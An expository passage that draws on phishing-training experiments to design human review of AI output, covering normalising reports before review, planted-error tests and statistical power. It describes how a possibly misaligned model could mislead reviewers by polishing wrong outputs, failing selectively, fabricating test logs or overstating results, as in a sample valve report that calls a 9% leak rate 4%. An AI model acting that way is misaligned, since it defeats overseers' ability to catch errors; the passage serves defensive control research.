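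The centre randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four groups, people who clicked immediately saw training material. This was either a static page of advice or an interactive series of questions, and was either general or about the email the person had just clicked. Subsets of each group received the emails in different orders, so that a run of easy emails at the end could not be mistaken for a benefit of training.

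The table covers seven of the ten emails and shows the share of people who clicked on each. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
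| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten emails, training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. This effect was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Overall failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the password email to 30.8% for the vacation policy email, a gap 17 times as large as the effect of training. Training made almost no difference to the failure rate for the vacation email, although estimates for single emails are imprecise, and this one has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

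How well a message fits the workplace explains some of this variation, because a change in vacation policy concerns everyone. But nearly everyone at the centre also used an Outlook account, and hardly anyone fell for the message that their account had been suspended, perhaps because they had seen similar messages too often.

Training had little chance to work because few people received much of it. Only those who clicked saw the material, and about 10% of recipients clicked on the median email. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. In an earlier laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on training. The 1.7-point figure therefore measures the training programme as busy employees use it, and the same material might do more for someone who studied it.

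Compulsory training did not look any better. All staff had to take an annual security course, and those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison is weaker than the trial because it had no group that never took the course, so it could not have detected a benefit that lasted the whole year.

About 10% of employees had failed at least one phishing test after the first month, and 56% had after the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the last. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a person will pass the next, and catching one planted error is probably weak evidence that a reviewer will catch another.

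### The result for interactive training

One result looks more encouraging. Among people who failed a test and saw interactive training, those who completed it had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who did not. A manager might conclude that everyone should complete interactive training.

However, the centre randomly chose who was offered this training, not who finished it. People who answer every question on a page they could close may already be more careful in general, and would perhaps have clicked less often even without training (a selection effect).

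Ho and colleagues take this possibility seriously but argue that if careful people both complete training and click less, those who completed the static training should have done better too, and they did not. The argument has some force, but completing a static page meant scrolling to the end and pressing a button, while completing the interactive version meant answering all the questions. With general material, people completed 33% of static sessions and 16% of interactive ones, so those who completed the interactive version may have been a more diligent minority.

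Comparing the groups as the centre assigned them avoids the problem. Averaged over the ten emails, the failure rate was about 12.0% in the two interactive groups and 12.1% in the two static ones. These rates give no sign that interactive training works better, but they do not rule it out, because so few people completed the training that even a real benefit to them would hardly change a group's average.

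Hydari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in records of 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who engaged with the training page after clicking were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Perhaps a harmless mistake followed by a friendly lesson makes people bolder. But these employees also chose whether to engage, so the finding is open to the same doubt as the 19% result.

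Such comparisons can be misleading. In the university records, 20% of people who clicked on one test email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this 11-point gap came from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the effect of the lesson cannot be separated from that of the click using these records.

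The design of the page seemed to affect repeat clicking. It largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails, but was slightly more common after pages that marked the warning signs in the email. People may have learned to look for those particular signs, which would not help with an email that had different ones.

### What helped at another company

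The study by Lain and colleagues ran for 15 months and covered 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. The company randomly varied whether people who fell for an email saw a training page, whether the emails carried a warning, and whether people who reported an email were always told whether they were right.

Training seemed to do harm. The group that received it clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in an equally large group that did not, and took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27% more often. The training may have made people feel protected. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

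*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment at a partner company, which tested which part of training works, if any. The researchers sent 4,554 employees three test emails over six weeks. This time training did reduce failures, but a notice about the possible consequences of failing worked at least as well, although it taught people nothing about phishing. Few employees read the training content. The researchers conclude that training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, and that employees fail mainly because of inattention rather than lack of knowledge. Neither mandatory training for the most susceptible employees nor rewards for reporting helped significantly.

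Rozema and Davis found no significant effect from lectures, with or without exercises. Their paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports, because the untrained group had only 462 people. If a tenth of them clicked, the margin of error for that group alone would be about 2.7 percentage points, enough to hide an effect as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports a much better result. Among more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations, continuous training and testing halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails, because failure rates also depend on which email is sent. At UC San Diego Health, replacing the email about vacation policy with the one about a traffic ticket would have cut failures by 40% without any training.

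Warnings on the emails themselves had by far the largest effect in the 15-month study.

| Warning on the test emails | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short ("looks suspicious") | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed, with reasons | 1,289 | 893 |

A short warning cut clicks by 64%. Adding reasons to it, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address, made no significant further difference. Unlike a course, the warning appeared while the reader was deciding what to do with an email, and it was about that specific email.

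A serious caveat is that the company put warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct, and some people may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter would also flag harmless emails, and readers who kept seeing false warnings might stop paying attention to them. Software that flagged doubtful passages in AI output would have the same problem.

The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Around 10% of the reports on test emails arrived within 5 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. People kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told their reports were correct reported more. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department examined only about 1.5 emails a day from more than 21,000 users. An organisation can stop an attack that most of its staff would miss, as long as a few report it quickly.

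This works because many people receive the same phishing email, whereas often only one reviewer sees a given AI output. An organisation could send its most important outputs to several people. If each had a 20% chance of catching an error and their chances were independent, at least one of five reviewers would catch it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice they would do less well, because an error that fits one reviewer's expectations probably fits the others' too. It would take less work to recheck a model's similar outputs whenever one reviewer reports an error.

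### AI-written phishing and the loss of spelling mistakes

Spelling mistakes are becoming less useful as a warning sign of phishing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 56 papers on phishing messages written with language models, report that these messages contain fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors. Their vocabulary and sentence lengths are also closer to those of ordinary business email.

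Some training still teaches people to look for grammatical errors, which plausible phishing emails may not contain. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a study in which participants learned nine warning signs, including grammatical errors, before they sorted emails. Few of the emails contained such errors, because the researchers wanted them to resemble plausible workplace phishing. Someone who has learned to look for mistakes may assume that a well-written message is safe, just as a reviewer may assume that polished AI output was prepared with care.

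It is less clear that AI-written phishing fools more people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports a user study in which people were less suspicious of AI-written messages than of real phishing emails. The AI messages were also more personal, so better writing may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues point out that few studies measure actions such as clicking or paying. Many instead test whether people can tell that an AI wrote the message. That is a different skill from spotting phishing, because someone can recognise AI writing and still believe it, and plenty of legitimate email is now AI-written too.

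A survey of 180 US workers suggests that how well a phishing message fits the recipient's work still matters when the writing is good. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked the workers to rate AI-written test messages that contained different amounts of detail about their workplace. More detail made messages more convincing on average, but each step up in the study's levels of detail added only 2.4 points out of 100. Participants said that details matching their role and routine made a message credible, and that wrong or vague details or a request through an unusual channel made them suspicious. They knew that every message was a simulation, so the survey measures how plausible the messages seemed, not how many people would have detected them.

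If good writing no longer separates honest messages from dishonest ones, checking whether a request is real makes more sense than studying its wording. An employee can look up the vacation policy on the organisation's own site instead of following the link, and a reviewer can compare a claim with the test records. Such checks are even more important with a model that works inside an organisation, because it may have read the same documents as the reviewer and would seldom get the familiar details wrong.

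### Testing reviewers and changing the system

An organisation that wants to train its reviewers should first test the training against a control group. It would randomly choose who gets the training, give everyone planted errors of the same graded difficulty, and compare the groups as assigned, including people who skipped the course. Comparing only those who finished would repeat the problem with the 19% result. The test should run for months, because a reminder may make people more careful only briefly.

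The number of planted errors it needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change in the miss rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments of wrong outputs. A fall from 40% to 30% needs about 350 per group. A fall from 40% to 38%, similar in size to the effect at UC San Diego Health, needs about 9,300. These figures assume that the judgments are independent, so a few reviewers who each judge many outputs would have to judge more. Most organisations could not detect such a small improvement, but they would also be unwise to rely on it.

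The phishing trials found that training barely changed how often people clicked, so there is little reason to expect more from training alone. That result also casts doubt on part of the Phish Scale, which subtracts up to 8 points from an email's fit score for training, enough to move the fit from strong to medium or even weak. Reviewers may get more out of a course, because they have more time than someone clearing an inbox and checking is their job. But phishing emails and AI errors are both usually rare, and the prevalence effect leads even trained people to miss rare targets more often.

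Ho and colleagues recommend spending limited money on technical measures instead. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* names two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. A password manager compares the site's address with the one it has stored, so it does not fill in the password on a fake site, even if the login page is a perfect copy. This protection does not depend on how alert, suspicious or well trained the employee is.

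Some checks on AI output can work the same way. Software can divide 36 by 400, run a program's tests, or confirm that a cited document exists, regardless of how good the report looks. A system can also require a second approval before a risky change takes effect, which limits the harm when one reviewer accepts an error.

Such measures cover only the problems their designers foresaw. Ho and colleagues note that theirs protect against certain kinds of phishing and can be inconvenient to use. Software that checks arithmetic will not detect that a test measured the wrong thing, so people still have to judge what the software cannot check. An organisation can change what these reviewers see, as some already do by displaying email as plain text.

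## Putting outputs into a plain, fixed form before review

Normalising means using software to put every AI output into one plain, fixed form before a reviewer sees it. A mail program in plain-text mode does something similar when it drops the sender's colours, logos and buttons and keeps the words. The model under review then has no control over layout and less control over tone, so both should sway the reviewer less.

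Style control, by contrast, corrects for presentation after judging. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied such a correction to an AI judge that favoured long answers. Before the correction, an early GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or wordy. The correction narrowed that range to 42% to 52%. Correcting the scores makes a ranking fairer, but it comes too late to help a reviewer who has already accepted an error.

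### One output, step by step

Suppose the model that tested the valves sends this report:

> **Your valves passed with flying colours!**
>
> After a rigorous and comprehensive analysis, I am fully confident that this batch meets your requirements.
>
> - **Leak rate: 4%**, comfortably within the 5% limit
> - Full pressure in every test
> - Excellent workmanship throughout
>
> Of the 400 valves in the test, 36 leaked (test log 17). The gauge may read slightly low below 10 °C.

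1. **Strip the decoration.** A program deletes bold type, colours, emojis and exclamation marks, and leaves the words and numbers alone.
2. **Fix the order and length of the fields.** Every report has the same fields in the same order, so the warning about the gauge always appears under "Doubts" and not wherever the model chose to put it. Each claim gets one short sentence. A claim that is too long becomes two sentences, because cutting it could remove a condition.
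3. **List each claim beside its evidence.** The leak rate goes next to the counts it came from. If the report offers no evidence for a claim, the form says so.
4. **Remove praise and unsupported confidence.** "Flying colours", "rigorous", "fully confident" and "comfortably" all go. The gauge warning stays, because it describes a specific doubt. "Excellent workmanship" could be flattery or a claim about the valves, and in such cases it is safer to list the phrase without evidence than to delete it.
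5. **Keep the original available.** The reviewer can open it at any time, along with a record of what the software removed.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the batch meet the 5% limit on leaks? | – |
| Conclusion | Yes | Claims below |
| Claim | The leak rate is 4%. | 36 of 400 valves leaked (test log 17) |
| Claim | Every test was at full pressure. | None given |
| Claim | Workmanship is excellent. | None given |
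| Coverage | 400 valves; size of batch not stated | Test log 17 |
| Doubts | The gauge may read slightly low below 10 °C. | None given |

The report is still wrong, and the reviewer still has to divide 36 by 400, but the numbers are now on the same line as the claim. The form also makes it easier to notice that the batch size is missing.

Removing praise and bold type should mainly make reviewers less lenient, because both tend to appear on right and wrong outputs alike. Putting claims beside their evidence could make reviewers better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because a mismatch between a claim and its evidence is a sign of an error.

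The easiest way to put outputs into a fixed form is to have the model under review fill in a template. This standardizes the layout, but the model still selects which claims, evidence and doubts to list. If the model might be misaligned, something else should make that selection.

### Fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules always give the same result for the same input, and a developer can test each rule separately. But they delete words regardless of meaning. A program that removes "excellent" wherever it appears will also turn "an excellent conductor" into "a conductor", and a word list can't be used to check whether the evidence supports "comfortably". Fixed rules work well for stripping decoration, but matching claims to evidence and judging tone usually require a second AI model.

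*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on telling human from AI contributions to peer reviews, used a model to rewrite the reviews and hide their writing style. One set of instructions was to remove the first person, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and to aim for 12 to 25 words per sentence. A stricter set allowed only statements of fact, each 12 to 18 words long.

Several of these rules would harm a check for errors. Removing hedges turns a report that a gauge "may read slightly low" into a claim that it does. A minimum length encourages the rewriter to pad short sentences. In the paper's example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) becomes a statement that the reviewed work has none, which would be false if it had some but needed more. The model also worked sentence by sentence, so it could not have moved a claim next to evidence from another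 paragraph.

After the first rewrite, the procedure reworked only the sentences that still broke a rule. This is worth copying because each further rewrite could change the meaning.

### Meaning lost in rewriting

AI models can change what a text claims even when asked only for light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars. The instructions ranged from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar or making only necessary corrections. They then converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

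When the students revised their own essays, they made small changes that varied from essay to essay. The models made larger changes, mostly of the same kind, even when asked for minimal edits. In one essay, a student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps".

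The study probably overstates the risk for normalising. The models received an expert's comments on each essay, and some comments concerned the argument, so some changes were invited, though emotional language changed even more without these comments. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. The three models were small, and newer models have since overtaken them. The task was to improve essays rather than make them neutral. Still, even with minimal edits the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives, when a normaliser should use fewer.

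A program can catch some of these changes by checking that every number, unit, name and "not" in the original also appears in the rewritten version. It would miss the reversed comparison in the student's essay, because both versions contain "not" and neither contains a number. A person or another model has to compare the two texts to find that kind of change.

A rewriter can also hide a mistake from the reviewer by correcting it. If the original report gave 36 out of 400 as a 4% leak rate and the rewriter changed it to 9% in the form, the reviewer would see the correct rate while the buyer received the report with the wrong one. The rewriter should therefore copy figures exactly, and nobody should treat approval of the form as approval of the original unless the two agree.

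Choosing a second model to rewrite outputs is difficult in AI control, because the models a company can trust most are also more likely to misread technical work. A compromise is to have the second model select and arrange sentences from the original without rewording them. This keeps some of the original tone but removes most opportunities to change the meaning.

Even selecting claims is error-prone. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out the claims in scientific papers and in AI answers about them. It found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in one set of texts, and 62% of those that an older AI model had listed in another. If a normaliser misses a claim, a reviewer who reads only the form won't check it.

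### Email, source code and blinded review

Plain-text email is the most familiar precedent. It removes a copied logo and can show the real address behind a link, but it doesn't change how well a message fits the reader's work. The vacation policy email in the UC San Diego Health trial would be just as plausible in plain text. Neither that trial nor the work by Lain and colleagues tested plain-text display, so neither shows how much it helps.

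Programmers have a more developed version of the idea. Unicode, the standard that gives computers a common set of characters for the world's writing systems, makes it possible for two different lines of code to look the same on screen. A reviewer can then approve something other than what the computer will run. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) recommends several defences:

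- Editors should display code according to its structure, not as if it were ordinary prose.
- Editors should have an option to make invisible characters visible.
- Tools should convert code into a plain-text form that displays correctly everywhere. A project can require this conversion, which also protects people whose review software ignores the other advice.
- Software should warn about names that look alike but differ.

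According to the standard, better display cannot solve every problem. Two lookalike names may be in different files, so looking at a single line will not expose them. Highlighting every character that resembles a Latin letter would cause too many false alarms for people who write in other scripts.

Some of its advice also applies to AI output. An editor that marks invisible characters must preserve their effect on the surrounding text. In one example, losing that effect would make an Arabic sentence saying that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google appear to say the reverse. The Unicode Consortium also advises against silently normalising quoted text inside a program. A normaliser for AI output should therefore leave quotations and data unchanged. The document sets rules and doesn't report an experiment, so it has no figures on how many more problems reviewers catch.

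Blinded peer review, which hides the authors' names, has more evidence behind it. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers the same paper but varied which author was named, if any. When only the prominent author was named, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no one was named and 65% when only the little-known author was named. The experiment shows that removing a cue can change verdicts, but not which group judged the paper best.

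Evidence that blinding makes reviews better is weaker. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), each of 127 manuscripts went to two reviewers, only one of whom saw the authors' names. Reviews without the names scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 for the others. The blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that the share of high quality scores rose from 49% to 55% when a Finnish medical journal switched to blinded review, though other changes over time could have contributed.

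*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled randomised trials and found that blinding had no clear effect. The estimated improvement in quality was 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.36. The estimate for rejections was even less certain, ranging from 61% lower odds to 50% higher.

The 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn is the most relevant because the paper under review contained eight planted errors. Reviewers mentioned about two of them on average, whether or not they knew who had written the paper. Hiding a name removes a distraction without making errors easier to see, and removing decoration from AI output may have the same limitation.

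### What a plain form cannot fix

A plain form does not expose fabricated evidence, and its official appearance might make an invented test log more convincing. The reviewer needs a link to a record that the model could not have written, such as the log stored by the test equipment.

A "Coverage" field prompts reviewers to ask how large the batch is, but a form can reveal only the omissions its designer thought of, and it can also create new ones. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive, in which software turned search results into standard text for an AI agent. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the tool returned only 20 of them, and its text began "Found 20 document(s)".

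Jeffries showed three AI reviewers false answers based on incomplete text, for example that an archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. The reviewers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments when they saw the incomplete text, and rejected them in all 90 when the text stated what was missing. These results cover incomplete searches, incomplete lists and estimates that looked exact. For another defect, where one kind of identification number could be mistaken for another, fuller wording only reduced acceptances from 18 to 14 out of 30.

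The choice of question also mattered. In another test of 46 false answers, Jeffries asked reviewers either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct, with or without extra facts.

| Question | Share of false answers accepted, tool's text only | Share accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

A reviewer using a fixed form could easily check only that each entry matches the evidence beside it, so the form should include a question about whether the conclusion is right and list what the work did not cover. Human reviewers may respond less uniformly than these models did. Some of the fuller text also included instructions for using the results, which may have added to the effect.

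Normalising also doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to check. One polished paragraph can become a dozen lines of claims, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of forms a day may stop reading them. Controlling the pace of requests addresses that problem more directly. The form could also become less effective as reviewers get used to it, as could the "Early Draft" label.

Some formatting carries information, and removing it can introduce errors. Without superscripts, 10³ becomes 103. Without strikethrough, crossed-out text looks like part of the document. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together, so removing it can change what the program does or stop it running. Rules for removing formatting therefore have to differ between prose, mathematics and code.

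The experiments on matched wording suggest that deleting an honest, well-calibrated model's expressions of confidence would remove useful information. A possible compromise is a separate confidence field that software, not the model, fills in based on the model's past accuracy on similar tasks. This field would be less reliable for a misaligned model, which could fail selectively.

### Evidence from people who check AI output

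There is very little direct evidence that normalising helps human reviewers of AI output. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure by giving people the same outputs in original and normalised form and counting both missed errors and false alarms.

The closest study is the student experiment on highlighted evidence, which tested removing one kind of decoration. Students caught more of the wrong answers without highlights. This supports removing highlights chosen by the model, though the experiment was small.

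Another experiment suggests that plain text is not always best. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. The experiment compared four formats that contained the same reasoning and were laid out using fixed templates. One format was ordinary text. The other three presented the reasoning as short text segments, lines resembling computer code, or a diagram. These three also colour-coded quantities, summarised the problem, and let students move through the solution step by step.

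| Format | Correct verdicts | Located the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts alone are weak evidence, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could barely measure false alarms. The figures for locating the wrong step are more convincing, since being stricter does not help a student pick the right step out of four to seven. The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time, which is probably a mistake in at least two of the three cases. The differences in time between individual formats could be due to chance.

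These results conflict less with the highlighting experiment than they seem to. The highlights only marked the facts the model had used, whereas the diagram showed which numbers went into each calculation, so students could check the steps one at a time. A normalised form should probably keep this kind of structure, even if that requires more than plain text, as long as every output uses the same template and the model does not determine what stands out.

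A more direct test of listing claims beside their evidence had disappointing results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit AI-written texts about scientific papers. Each person did one task with ordinary source links and another with a display that matched the AI's claims to evidence, marked unsupported claims and showed what the AI had left out.

With the claim display, average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But participants kept about as much of its text (75%) as they did with ordinary links (73%), and they rated the display as harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the new display took up attention and that people short of time relied on the AI's text despite their doubts. The study measured how much people edited, not how many errors they corrected, so it would have missed better edits of the same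 length. It also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because the system had been too slow for them. Even so, listing unsupported claims evidently does not guarantee that reviewers will act on them. A review form could require a decision on each unsupported claim before the reviewer can approve the whole output, though this would add work for each output.

### How to test it

A good test would randomly assign reviewers to see either original or normalised outputs, with the same planted errors in both. A third group could see outputs with only the decoration removed. If that group did as well as the group with normalised outputs, the organisation could avoid the risks of a rewriter.

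The test also needs to include correct outputs, because normalising might just make reviewers stricter. The table shows two ways the share of errors found could rise from 50% to 60%.

| Case | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Leniency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Normalised, reviewer better at telling | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
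| Normalised, reviewer only stricter | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The number of reviews follows from the formula for testing a training course. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a reasonable target is about 390 independent reviews of wrong outputs per group. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 28% takes about 440 reviews of right outputs.

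Reviews are not independent if the same person does several, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If each reviewer judges m outputs of a kind, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With ten wrong and ten right outputs per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The targets then rise to about 740 reviews of wrong outputs and 840 of right ones, or roughly 85 reviewers per group. With three groups and five minutes per output, that is about 425 hours of reviewing, nearly three times as much as Wen and colleagues used. The test should also include many different errors, since a result based on two or three may not apply to others.

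Before the test, someone not taking part should compare each normalised output with its original. If the rewriter has deleted a planted error from the normalised version, the output should stay in the test and count as a miss if a reviewer accepts it, because in real use the faulty original would be released. Replacing such outputs would hide one of the main drawbacks of rewriting.

The result of this test may not carry over to AI control, for two reasons. First, ordinary outputs are about equally polished whether right or wrong, so the test may understate the benefit against a model that polished its wrong outputs more than its right ones. Second, half of the outputs are wrong, which would keep reviewers more alert than they are in everyday work. Repeating the test with errors in only one output in ten would take about 7,400 reviews per group to include 740 of wrong outputs, so it is worth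 doing only if the smaller test finds a benefit.

The test should record review time as well as accuracy. If the normalised form takes longer to review, reviewers of the original should get the same extra time, because they might find as many additional errors with that time alone.
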